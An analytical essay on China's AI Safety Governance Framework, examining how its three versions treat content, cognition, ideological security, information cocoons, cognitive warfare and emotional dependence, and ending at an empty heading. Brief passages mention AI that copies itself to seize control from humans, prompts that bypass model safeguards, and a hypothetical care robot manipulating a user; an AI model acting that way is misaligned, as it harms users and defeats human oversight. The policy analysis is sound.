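# Cognitive and ideological risk in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

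## What is the framework, and what do its terms for cognition and ideology mean?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and measures to address them. Its publisher, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), writes China's cybersecurity standards and has released a new version every September since 2024. Much of the list would be familiar to engineers anywhere, such as models that fail under attack, data leaks and disrupted chip supplies. Some entries, though, concern what people read, think and believe. The first version has a heading for "cognitive risks" and lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content can threaten. These phrases have a history in Chinese official and academic writing that the English translations do not always convey.

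### Who writes it

TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guides its work on this project. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. That may overstate the formal chain of command, though the two clearly work together. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, lists the Publicity Department (another English name for the Propaganda Department) and the party's cyberspace office (another name for the CAC) as separate organisers of China's yearly cybersecurity week.

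TC260 has released every version during that week: version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The drafters have varied. For version 1.0, the committee gathered input from across the AI field, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the work on version 2.0, and the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. The state news agency carried the official notice for version 3.0 in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The notice names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre but not CNCERT. Its list ends with "other" institutes and companies, so CNCERT may still have taken part.

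### Guidance that turns into standards

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes it to legal clients as non-binding guidance, and the CAC's announcement of version 2.0 calls it a "technical document" of the committee. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster.

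In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter, reports that the committee also issued a document on AI emergency response on 22 September 2025.

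It is harder to say how much of this the framework caused, since the committee that writes it also writes the standards and might have produced some of them anyway. The same institutions are often involved. CNCERT, the CAC's data centre, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud company are all among the drafters of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI.

How seriously to take the list depends partly on whether TC260 writes mainly for foreign or Chinese readers. The entries may be there for show if the framework is diplomacy, but if it is a work plan for Chinese agencies, they are a fair guide to what officials want companies to control.

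One sign that the framework is meant for foreign readers is its official English text. TC260 also presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals on international AI rules that the CAC issued on 18 October 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Facing AI Employing a Safe Approach*. Version 1.0 includes a call for an AI governance body within the United Nations framework and a stronger voice for developing countries. When version 2.0 came out, a CNCERT official quoted in China Daily spoke of multilateral cooperation and sharing the technology's benefits worldwide.

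Sheehan and Singer, however, conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They note that version 2.0 was released during cybersecurity week, a thoroughly domestic event, and that China presented a different initiative at the UN General Assembly meetings a week later. The publicity for version 3.0 fits their reading. In the state broadcaster's report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official of the CAC's data centre talks about gaps in compliance testing, and an industry representative talks about turning shared practice into industry and national standards. The remarks aimed at a foreign audience are less specific about the work to be done. A researcher at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies says that China offers the world a practical reference and helps countries of the Global South build AI capacity. Still, TC260 did not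 try to hide the phrase "ideological security" from outsiders, since it appears in the official English text of version 1.0.

### How the list works

Version 1.0 begins with principles, followed by risks and technical countermeasures. It then covers wider governance measures for government, industry and the public, and ends with safety guidelines for developers, service providers and users. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a report from the European standards expert in China, finds the same overall structure in the second version. The official notice of the third version describes its logic as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance.

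TC260 sorts the risks by where they come from. An inherent risk lies in the technology itself: in models and algorithms, in data or in computing systems. An application risk comes from how people use or misuse AI, and version 1.0 puts cognitive risk in this class. From version 2.0 on there is also a class of derivative risks, meaning wider effects on society, the environment or ethics, such as lost jobs. (Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to version 1.0, but the official text has two.)

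A table at the end of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) matches each risk to numbered countermeasures. For example, the framework would class an office worker pasting confidential files into a chatbot as information leakage through improper use. The table lists only one countermeasure for this risk, a safeguard to keep AI systems within the law when they output sensitive data, even though the worker's mistake was to enter the data. The table therefore shows which measures TC260 assigned to a risk, but not whether they would do much about it.

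### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* in the framework's title can mean either "safety" or "security", depending on the context, and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warn that this often makes it unclear which kind of risk is being discussed. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which is about preventing harm in general, from security, which often implies an adversary. Mark translates the framework's title as "AI *Security* Governance Framework", which the Chinese also allows.

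Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security", so the official translators had to choose between them each time. Under the heading "information and content safety", version 1.0 names threats to "the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security". In English, the change of word marks a shift from protecting people to protecting the state. That shift is much less visible in the Chinese text.

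Because *anquan* covers both safety and security, state security can appear under the heading of AI safety without anyone having slipped it in. The word "safety" in the English title is equally poor evidence that an entry is about harm to users, and it does not settle whether TC260 has an enemy in mind. Readers have to judge from each entry who might be harmed and who, if anyone, would be causing the harm.

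### The four terms

*Information content risk* is the risk that AI produces or spreads false, illegal or harmful material. For example, a chatbot might invent a report that a local bank has run out of cash, and a customer might forward it to friends.

An *information cocoon* is a narrowed view of the world that comes from seeing only material matched to one's profile. English speakers often call this a "filter bubble". For example, if someone watches a few videos about a miracle diet, the app may show them little else for months. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every video is accurate.

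*Cognitive warfare* means organised efforts to change what a population believes or values, and people who use the term often mean efforts by a foreign state. For example, a government might run thousands of fake accounts that pose as citizens of a neighbouring country and tell voters there that their army could never defend them.

*Ideological security* is a Chinese official term for protecting the state's guiding ideology, in practice Communist Party doctrine, from challenge. If a student asked a chatbot about political systems and got a persuasive case against one-party rule, the answer would count as an ideological security risk even if it contained no false statements and did the student no harm. TC260 uses the term in version 1.0 without defining it, presumably because Chinese officials and companies already know it.

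### What Chinese scholars meant by cognition

The cognitive vocabulary was in use before TC260 adopted it. Huang, Zheng and Shang, researchers at an engineering research centre in Zhengzhou and at Fudan University, published an account of it in English more than a year before version 1.0. Their paper, *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (2023), models the mind as three regions: what a person believes, what they doubt and what they have never heard of. Information moves propositions from one region to another. For example, someone who hears that an unseen object is red doubts it at first, believes it after seeing the object, and doubts it again after learning that a red lamp may have been shining on it.

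An attacker in this scheme feeds people material chosen to shift propositions between the regions, and a defender tries to recognize the attacker's intentions. The paper describes attack as something its own side can do too. It says "we can consciously publish carefully crafted information" to rearrange what the other side believes, with the goal of subduing an enemy without fighting.

Yet their list of AI's threats to cognition goes well beyond conflict. It includes deepfakes and targeted manipulation, but also over-reliance on AI and the accompanying decline in critical thinking and in people's ability to decide for themselves. Cognitive security in this sense therefore covers both a hostile propaganda campaign and a student who no longer works anything out without help.

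Cognitive warfare is a narrower term. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, a study of generative AI and international security, 贾 (Jia) and 王 (Wang) (2025) define it as changing people's thinking, beliefs, values and loyalties by non-violent means, in pursuit of a state's political, strategic and ideological goals. The idea is not purely Chinese, as they cite a NATO command for part of their definition. On their account, AI increases the volume of propaganda. A propaganda office used to need hours or days to make one good item. With a language model, it can put out thousands of variants and keep the few that catch on with a given audience. This material also causes lasting pollution, because later readers and AI models draw on it.

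Their evidence supports the claim about production better than the claim about minds. They had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write ten short fake news items about the discovery of alien life, with invented institutions and interviews. This showed that such items are easy to make, but not that anyone would believe them, because no readers took part. They also cite an experiment by Zeng Qinghuai and Mao Weizhun, who gave ChatGPT summaries of 173 American foreign-policy actions since 1950 and found that its retellings made the United States look better and its opponents worse. As described, that experiment compares only texts, so the idea that slanted texts change minds remains an assumption, though a reasonable one.

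The paper is also partisan. It nearly always presents the United States or "the West" as the attacker, and it dismisses Western warnings about Chinese cognitive warfare as the guilty party accusing its victim, although it accepts that both sides in the war in Ukraine practise cognitive warfare. Research on the security of the "cognitive domain" also still suffers from fragmented analytical frameworks, according to *认知域的智能博弈* by 何 (He) and 李 (Li) (2026) of the People's Public Security University.

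### Content, cognition and ideology

In simple terms, content is what someone says or a machine generates, cognition is its effect on the people who take it in, and ideology is the doctrine that the state wants to protect.

Each can occur without the others. The invented bank report is bad content even if no reader believes it. A feed of accurate articles that all lean one way can narrow a reader's view without containing any bad content. The chatbot's case against one-party rule challenges the doctrine even if it contains no errors and doesn't persuade the student. Jia and Wang make a similar division in their survey of earlier Chinese research, placing the manipulation of opinion under "cognitive security" and threats to ideological security under "political security".

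They do not keep to this division for long, though. Their definition of cognitive warfare includes ideological goals. They also say that an attacker who floods information channels can build a bigger information cocoon around a whole public, turning a side effect of personalised feeds into a weapon. And they count "historical nihilism", the party's label for accounts of the past that undercut its own, among the West's operations against China. By that usage, a foreign historian's article on a famine could be a content problem, an attack on Chinese readers' cognition and a threat to ideology all at once, and checking its facts would address only the content problem.

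## What does version 1.0 say about content, cognition and ideology?

TC260 lists 26 risks in version 1.0, half inherent and half from applications. The inherent risks form three groups. The application risks form four, which the official English text calls cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The cognitive group is the smallest of the seven, with two entries, but other groups also include concerns about what people read and believe.

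### Where the entries are

"Information and content safety" comes first among the cyberspace risks. Most of the others are IT security problems, such as automated cyberattacks or flaws that spread from one model to others built on it. The two cognitive risks are information cocoons and cognitive warfare. The ethical risks include "challenging traditional social order", listed between discrimination and AI that escapes human control.

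Version 1.0 classifies some content problems as inherent risks. It lists hallucination, where a model presents something untrue as fact, under models and algorithms, and "illegal or harmful information" in training data under data. The invented report of a bank running out of cash could therefore count as any of four risks. It is unreliable output if the model made it up, a data risk if the model learned it from a poisoned source, a content safety risk once it spreads, and cognitive warfare if a hostile group spread it on purpose. The classification matters because each risk has different countermeasures.

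The social order entry is the hardest to recognise as a safety risk. TC260 warns that AI may change "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and so disturb the stable running of society. This could happen without any deception. For example, a woman might discuss her plans with a chatbot, get sensible answers and decide not to have children. Read literally, the entry covers her change of mind, at least if enough other people do the same. The next entry is about AI that copies itself and tries "to seize control from humans". The list is not ranked, so the placement is no evidence that the drafters found the two equally worrying. They may have used the ethical group for long-term effects that fitted nowhere else.

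### The wording of the risks

"Ideological security" appears once, in the first sentence of the content safety entry, and has no entry of its own. That sentence lists it among the things threatened by four problems that AI-generated content can spread: false information, discrimination and bias, privacy leaks and "infringement issues".

None of the four problems clearly covers a threat to party doctrine. The chatbot's case against one-party rule need not be false or discriminatory, and it leaks and infringes nothing. The closest match is the warning in the entry's second sentence that a model may put out "illegal or damaging information" if users enter harmful content. Rules outside the framework determine whether a student's question about political systems counts as harmful and whether the answer counts as illegal. One of these is a Chinese standard for generative AI. According to CSET,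 a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, it has guidelines on answering questions about China's political system.

The information cocoon entry is almost entirely about user profiling. AI can collect information on users and analyse their "needs, intentions, preferences, habits", and even what the public is thinking over a given period. Services can then offer "formulaic and tailored" information, which makes cocoons worse. The entry does not cover how a cocoon affects the person inside it, such as whether they end up misinformed.

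TC260 wrote two sentences on cognitive warfare, and they describe rather different things. The first covers fake news, images and video, the propaganda of terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and interference in other countries' affairs. In the second, TC260 writes that "AI can shape public values and cognitive thinking" through social media bots that gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power". Discourse power is a Chinese political term for the ability to get one's own account of events heard and accepted. Agenda-setting, a term from media research, means influencing which topics people pay attention to. The second sentence doesn't require a falsehood, a foreign state or an enemy, so it would also cover a carmaker whose bots got a whole country talking about electric cars.

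The entry also names no attacker, whereas the supply chain entry blames "certain countries" for export restrictions, and Jia and Wang nearly always cast the West as the aggressor. The entry's first sentence describes the victims as "other countries", so the wording would apply equally to a Chinese operation abroad and a foreign one against China.

### Where the English differs from the Chinese

Outside translations offer a partial check on the official English. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), published two days after version 1.0, gives the Chinese for "ideological security" as 意识形态安全, which the official English translates exactly. In the social order entry, however, the official English uses "transforming" for AI's effect on traditional views, while China Media Project uses "subvert". A foreign reader could take "transforming" to mean a neutral or even welcome change.

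The group headings differ too. China Media Project quotes the Chinese name of the cyberspace group as 网络域风险, literally "network-domain risk". Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary, calls all four application groups "domains". If the cognitive heading follows this pattern, it refers to the "cognitive domain", the phrase He and Li use in their study. That phrase suggests territory to defend, like the military's land and sea domains, whereas "cognitive risks" could equally refer to problems such as users' forgetfulness.

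The official English is stronger in one place. It states that "there is a risk" of AI seizing control, whereas China Media Project's translation states only that this "is not ruled out". The official translators therefore did not soften the text throughout, and some of the differences are probably ordinary word choices.

### What TC260 assigned to each risk

The matching table gives these countermeasures for the four entries:

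| Risk | Countermeasure | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information and content safety | 4.2.1(a) | Protect a running model from interference and tampering |
| Information cocoons | 4.2.3(b) | Prevent abuse of AI systems that profile users from their inquiries |
| Cognitive warfare | 4.2.3(a), (b) and (c) | Find and regulate "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate" outputs; apply the same limits on profiling; step up research on testing AI-generated content |
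| Traditional social order | 4.2.4(a) and (b) | Filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination; have emergency controls in key sectors |

The measure for content safety matches the risk poorly. Protection from tampering would help if a hacker altered a bank's chatbot to recommend a scam, but a model can also spread false or biased content while working as its makers built it. China Media Project got a model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK to hallucinate about the Tiananmen massacre, and found it generally easy to get output from Chinese models that was politically harmful by Beijing's standards. On a generous reading, a prompt written to trick a model counts as interference, so the measure covers the entry's second sentence, but it still misses most of the first. The official translation did not cause this mismatch, since China Media Project's version of the measure also refers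 to "interference and tampering".

The social order measures match their risk even less closely. Preventing discrimination does nothing to preserve traditional views on work and children. The measure covers discrimination by gender and age, so it might even weaken those views slightly faster.

The table also pairs risks and measures loosely outside the cognitive and social entries, so the loose pairing there is weak evidence that the drafters did not take those entries seriously. Protection from tampering is again the measure listed for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for the risk that users mistake AI for a human, while an instruction to "clearly label outputs" is listed for software defects and backdoors. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* (2024) found that the technical measures largely lack provisions aimed at the most advanced dangers on the list, such as biological weapons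 and loss of control. The drafters seem to have assigned measures to many risks by group rather than one by one.

Two measures outside the technical column also bear on content and cognition. In section 5.2, TC260 calls for standards on labelling AI output, with explicit labels that users can see and implicit ones for tracing where material came from. The table lists this traceability system among the wider measures for application risks in general. On 14 September 2024, five days after version 1.0, the CAC published draft rules for visible and invisible marks on text, images, audio and video. According to *AI Safety in China #17*, the draft also required platforms to put warning labels on synthetic content. The CAC had required watermarks on AI-generated video since 2022, but China Media Project found that some major video companies removed them for paying subscribers.

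Under the other measure, guideline 6.1(d), developers should assess bias and find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to control "value and ethical risks". Alignment here means getting a model to act in line with chosen values, but the guideline doesn't specify which values. A developer who worked on fairness between ethnic groups and one who worked on loyalty to party doctrine could both claim to have followed it.

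### A news assistant that knows its reader

Suppose a reader keeps asking a news assistant about factory closures, so it starts leading each morning's summary with layoffs. Every story is accurate, but after a few months she believes that the whole economy is collapsing.

This is an information cocoon, for which the table lists only one technical measure, 4.2.3(b), on profiling. It would stop the provider from working out the reader's political views from her questions and selling them to a campaign. It might also stop the tailoring if officials treated ordinary personalisation as "abuse", but most recommendation services would then be in breach. The official English mentions only profiles built from "users' inquiries". An assistant that tracked only which stories she opened could produce the same summaries without falling under that wording, even though the risk entry mentions habits. No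 countermeasure involves showing her a wider range of news.

The measures for other risks would not add much. Output checks would find nothing untrue, and nobody has tampered with the model. A label would show the reader that AI wrote the summary but not why it chose those stories. The bias assessment in 6.1(d) might reveal that the assistant gives some readers too much bad news. The developer could respond by cutting bad news for everyone, which would give the reader a different narrow view.

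### A network of AI-run accounts

Suppose a contractor runs two thousand social media accounts that pose as residents of a foreign port city. A language model writes the accounts' posts, which oppose a planned harbour deal. The accounts also like and share posts by real residents who oppose it. This case is close to the cognitive warfare entry, and all three parts of section 4.2.3 apply.

Output checks could catch an invented claim, such as a forged contract, but they would do little about a post that calls the deal a disgrace, because that is an opinion. A provider can check what its own service produces, but the contractor can avoid those checks by downloading an open model and running it on private machines. The limits on profiling would hinder the contractor only if it relied on residents' questions to an AI service. Residents' public posts would probably reveal enough about them.

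Research on testing AI-generated content looks more useful, once it leads to a working detector. Even then, the detector would miss the accounts' likes and shares of real people's posts, which may be a large part of the operation. Lu Linyan and colleagues (2021), in *社交机器人驱动的计算宣传*, studied bots on the Chinese platform Weibo during eleven heated public events in 2019 and 2020. They extracted behavioural features from 2.2 million accounts, trained a model to recognise bots, and analysed a sample of 140,000 users. The bots amplified what others were saying (72.2%) more often than they tried to steer opinion, and amplification also had the stronger effect.

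The Weibo bots posted rarely, which helped them avoid the platform's controls, but they acted at the same time and posted nearly identical text. A language model can now easily vary the text, so shared timing may be the better clue. Finding it requires the platform's activity records, and testing the text is not a substitute. These events predate today's models and were not foreign operations, so the share of amplification in the harbour campaign could be quite different.

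Labelling would do little against this contractor, who has good reason to leave off visible labels. A label stored in a file's hidden data disappears when someone pastes the text into a post. Guideline 6.1(d) might lead one developer to make its model refuse the job, but the contractor would then try another model.

### Missing thresholds and tests

Version 1.0 sets no threshold for when tailored news becomes an information cocoon or when a group of accounts becomes cognitive warfare. TC260 proposes grading AI systems by risk and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", but gives no figure. Computing power would be a poor guide to these risks anyway, since a small model could write the harbour posts.

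There is also no measure of harm to cognition, although researchers can measure parts of it. Zhao and Zhang (2023), in *Time Change in Agenda Setting*, used Twitter data from the early Covid-19 pandemic to study how bots and news media affected the topics the public discussed. The public responded to bots after about one hour, and the effect lasted nine hours. The response to news media took about twelve hours, and the effect lasted twenty-four. If the harbour campaign worked at the same speed as the bots, a check that took a day would come too late for any single burst of posts.

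The study also gives some reason to doubt that "agenda-setting power" extends to shaping "public values". Zhao and Zhang relied partly on Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another. These tests don't prove that the bots caused the change. The study also measured what people talked about, which is different from what they value. The bots had their effect mainly on concrete topics, while news media did more to set the agenda on abstract ones.

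Version 1.0 leaves unclear what should be counted as a cognitive risk. In particular, it has no test for telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A later standard can't set numerical limits until its drafters know what to count. The lack of exact limits in version 1.0 is easier to excuse, because it is TC260's first edition of a guidance document. China Media Project calls it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", whose details would come later, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that version 2.0 added a rubric for grading risks.

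A city health bureau's chatbot might use a patient's age and worries to persuade him to get a flu vaccination, much as the harbour accounts profile residents and try to change their minds. Most people would object only to the accounts, presumably because the contractor hides who is speaking. Version 1.0 comes closest to making this distinction in its labelling proposal, which is meant to help users judge where information comes from. But an "AI-generated" label does not reveal who runs an account or what they want. The contractor could put it on every post and still pretend to speak for two thousand residents.

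## What changed in versions 2.0 and 3.0?

Version 2.0 adds a third class of risks, for the wider effects of AI on society. It also adds two concerns about the mind: that people who rely on AI will learn and create less on their own, and that they will become emotionally dependent on human-like machines. Version 3.0 keeps the three classes but devotes much of its text to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It is harder to establish what happened to older terms such as "cognitive warfare".

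### The three versions side by side

The middle column of this table is based on three accounts of version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer quote its official English text at several points, while SESEC and Geopolitechs summarise its contents. The last column is based on TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), except for the column's mentions of publicity.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0, as quoted or reported | Version 3.0 |
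| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative | The same three |
| Harmful content | "Information and content safety" opens the application risks | "Information content risks" | Illegal output appears as a result of bad training data and of attacks on models; agents now open the application risks |
| Ideological security | Named once, as something content can threaten | Reports do not mention it | Publicity does not mention it |
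| Information cocoons and cognitive warfare | One entry each | Reports do not mention them | Publicity does not mention them |
| Learning and creativity | No entry | Possible loss of "independent learning, research, and creative capacity" | Publicity does not mention them |
| Attachment to AI | No entry | Emotional dependence through "anthropomorphic interaction" | Emotional dependence and manipulation, in an entry on robots |
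| Work and social order | AI is "transforming traditional views" on work, fertility and education | "Significant decline in demand for traditional labor" | Effects on social structure and culture are part of the definition of derivative risks |
| Measures on content | Protection from tampering, output checks, a labelling proposal | Watermarks and tracing of AI-generated content | State media mention content identification and tracing |
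| Grading | Grades for AI systems | Grades for risks, with three factors and five levels | The same three factors |

Reports on version 2.0 don't mention cocoons, cognitive warfare or ideological security, but that is weak evidence that TC260 dropped them, because each report summarizes a long document in a page or two and concentrates on what was new. SESEC also found more detail in every section of version 2.0, which makes a wholesale removal unlikely. TC260 may still have merged or cut a few entries. Sheehan and Singer count "nearly thirty" risks, against 26 in version 1.0, and the new subjects alone (including energy use, learning, emotional dependence and research ethics) could have added more risks than the total grew by.

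The same caution applies to version 3.0. The official notice in 新华网 mentions an updated risk list and adjusted countermeasures without naming any of them. In the text itself, the application risks begin with agents, robots and cyberattacks, whereas in 2024 they began with content. But the application risks take up about six pages, and those three groups all begin on the first two, so information cocoons and cognitive warfare could still appear later.

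### A class for side effects

In version 3.0, TC260 traces application risks to misuse, abuse or malicious use. Derivative risks can arise even when everyone uses a product as its maker intended. For example, police can stop a campaign by shutting down the contractor that runs its two thousand fake accounts, but they have no one to arrest when all the students at a school use a chatbot to write their essays.

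SESEC reports that the derivative risks in version 2.0 include job losses, pressure on energy supplies, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation. Version 1.0 had already listed discrimination and loss of control among its ethical risks, and TC260's 2026 description of the derivative class includes loss of control. TC260 therefore seems to have built the class partly from the old ethical group and partly from new concerns.

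That overlap may explain why Geopolitechs wrongly says that version 1.0 had a derivative class covering job displacement, electricity use, students' loss of creativity and AI self-awareness. SESEC and Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, both date the class to 2025. Wen's interview with state television appears in Chinese in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) and in excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The date matters because if version 1.0 had already covered students who stop thinking for themselves, version 2.0 would have added little about risks to people's thinking.

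The vocabulary has since spread well beyond a standards committee. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of AI's "inherent and secondary risks". He also attended China's biggest AI gathering for the first time that month, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Two months later, the English contents page of version 3.0 had the heading "Secondary safety risks from AI", but the heading for the matching countermeasures still used "derivative". The Chinese word is the same in both headings, so the new English doesn't indicate a new meaning. Xi may have taken the distinction from the framework, or both may have drawn on language already common among officials.

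### From manipulation to ordinary use

Wang Yingchun, a commentator on version 2.0, described the new section as going beyond "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" (presumably much the same thing as cognitive warfare). On this reading, TC260 used to worry about what other people do to someone's mind, and now also worries about the effects of that person's own everyday use of AI.

The 2025 phrase about "independent learning, research, and creative capacity" is useful because it describes a harm that none of the content or cognitive entries in version 1.0 covers. For example, a student who has a chatbot write every essay for two years may become unable to write one alone, even if the essays are accurate and cover a range of views and nobody is trying to change her politics.

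Version 1.0 already included risks to the mind that need no manipulator, such as information cocoons and changes in people's views on having children, so TC260 was concerned with ordinary use in 2024. It worried mainly about what people see and think, and in 2025 it added what they are able to do and whom, or what, they are attached to. Huang, Zheng and Shang had written about over-reliance in 2023, so even this addition was new only to the framework.

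It is also unclear whether TC260 is more concerned about harm to individuals or to the country. A student who stops learning is worse off, and a country with many such students ends up with fewer scientists. The words "research" and "creative capacity" fit the national concern at least as well as the personal one, and SESEC's paraphrase, "threats to education and innovation", also suggests a national concern. The two concerns usually call for the same remedy, but they call for different remedies when a tool makes a laboratory more productive while its junior staff learn less. The quoted wording doesn't address that case.

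Emotional dependence more clearly concerns the individual. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening and gradually stops phoning his friends. The app's replies contain no lies or political messages, so a content filter would have nothing to remove. An "AI-generated" label would add nothing either, because he already knows he is talking to an AI.

The closest reported countermeasure is guidance to users on avoiding "sensitive data input or overuse", one of more than thirty measures Geopolitechs lists for the different stages of an AI product's life. Geopolitechs also reports plans to raise public awareness and create complaint channels. The guidance might help a parent who hasn't noticed how often a child uses a chatbot, but it would probably do less for the widower, who likes the app and has no complaint to make. The company can change how often the app messages him or whether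 it suggests that he call someone, but guidance for users doesn't require the company to do either.

### More attention to extreme risks

Cognition was a small part of the 2025 revision. Sheehan and Singer identify three main substantive changes, and only the one on labour and society includes the new items on learning and attachment. The other two concern open models, which anyone can download and alter, and catastrophic risks, such as terrorists learning about weapons from AI or humans losing control of AI. The 2024 list also included weapons and loss of control, but version 2.0 discusses them at greater length and recommends more specific measures. For example, TC260 calls on developers to keep sensitive material out of training data to reduce the weapons risk, and it suggests "circuit breakers" for loss of control.

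These measures are more concrete than anything reported for the new risks to the mind. An engineer can remove documents on nerve agents or build a switch that shuts off a system, but it is much less clear what an engineer should do to keep students learning.

Chinese commentary also emphasized the extreme risks. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, treats their inclusion as one of the most important updates in his explainer of version 2.0. In comments to China Daily, he stressed the framework's fit with international ideas such as "trustworthy AI" and with good practice abroad on content labelling. In the newspaper's own account, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) describes the main change as a move from a "static list of risks" to governance over a system's whole life.

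A longer list of other dangers reduces content's share of the document without weakening any rule about it, so the smaller share is not evidence that officials came to care less about content. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's focus on information content risks as "unwavering" and expect content controls to stay in the foreground.

### Agents, robots and the mind in version 3.0

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 names three new developments to worry about: automated cyberattacks, digital risks that spill over into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. None of them is about what people believe. Version 3.0 also gives more space to agents than to the derivative risks. An appendix on managing the risks of agents fills about nine pages of the Chinese text, while the derivative risks take up about two and their countermeasures about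 one.

Wen attributes the shift to what AI can now do. He argues that the internet mostly carried behaviour and information from the real world into a virtual one, whereas agents act in the virtual world and have effects in the real one. Agents can also cause harm without misleading anyone. If a chatbot wrongly reports that a supplier is bankrupt, it does damage only if a clerk believes it, but an agent with access to the company's accounts could cancel the order itself.

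Several of the inherent risks still concern content. TC260 warns that false or biased training data can affect a model's "value alignment", make its output less reliable and even lead it to produce illegal information. Like the alignment guideline in version 1.0, the entry does not specify which values the model should have. Another entry covers malicious instructions that bypass a model's safeguards and make it output illegal information. The problem fits better here than in the 2024 content entry, because protection from tampering makes more sense as a remedy for attacks than for false content in general. TC260 also lists inaccurate output about individuals as a separate risk and describes the harm as damage to the person's rights.

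More surprisingly, TC260 objects under unreliable safety mechanisms that the makers of closed models design these mechanisms alone, with opaque rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. It may have had foreign companies in mind, but the description would also fit a Chinese chatbot that refuses a political question without explaining why. TC260 also lists the opposite problem in open models, whose safeguards anyone can weaken or remove.

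The clearest passage on the mind is in the part on embodied AI (AI with a physical body), which covers robots that keep people company, help at home or care for the sick. TC260 warns that human-like design can lead users to misunderstand what the machine is and can cause "emotional dependence and manipulation", which may harm them psychologically.

This entry blurs the contrast between manipulation and ordinary use. An elderly woman might come to rely on a care robot that acts hurt whenever she mentions cancelling the subscription. She would be using it normally while its maker manipulated her. TC260 puts the two problems in one entry and classes them as application risks rather than side effects on society, which gives a regulator a product to examine and a company to hold responsible. The entry is about machines with bodies, so the widower's phone app would have to come under another heading,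 even if it ran the same software.

央广网 reports that the technical countermeasures in version 3.0 include safety testing, content identification and tracing, and that companies are to improve their internal management and emergency procedures. Content identification continues the research on testing AI-generated material that version 1.0 called for. It may help against forged videos, but it can't detect that someone has become dependent on a robot that says only harmless things.

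### Five grades and no measure of the mind

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems. In version 2.0, TC260 began grading risks by three factors: where AI is applied, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. SESEC lists the five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and its drafters leave each sector's regulators to adapt it.

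None of the three factors measures what happens to a person's mind. In the case of the contractor with two thousand fake accounts, a small model can write the posts, so the level of intelligence is low, and posting on social media is an everyday application. The contractor is the model's only user, but a whole city may read the posts, so an official could call the risk low by counting users or major by counting readers.

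The factors work somewhat better for the student and her essays. A regulator could treat schools as a sensitive setting and give a high grade to any homework tool with millions of pupils. That would be a reasonable first screen, since a slight harm to many children may matter more than a severe one to a few. But a tutor that makes pupils work through each step could get the same grade as a service that hands them finished essays, because both are capable, popular and used in schools. To tell them apart, someone would have to check how well pupils write without help after a year of using each one.

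Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and has an appendix on grading. 央广网 reports more emphasis on matching measures to the level of risk, which makes a wrong grade more serious. In its report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data centre says that regular professional testing is still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the reliability of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a combination of self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators. The tests Wang lists all examine the AI system itself. The checks Li describes could include studies of users, but neither official mentions any.

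Ideological harm fits into the scheme more easily than dependence does, because officials can grade the setting without having to show that a chatbot's answers changed anyone's mind. The CAC could class answering political questions as a high-risk application and require stricter controls on every large chatbot.

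## Is this risk management or political control of content?

Critics see the framework's entries on content and ideology as political control presented as safety. Defenders say that AI propaganda, manipulation and dependence do real harm, and that other governments and companies are also trying to prevent it. The framework is only guidance, so the question is better judged by what China's rules and standards require companies to do.

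### The case for political control

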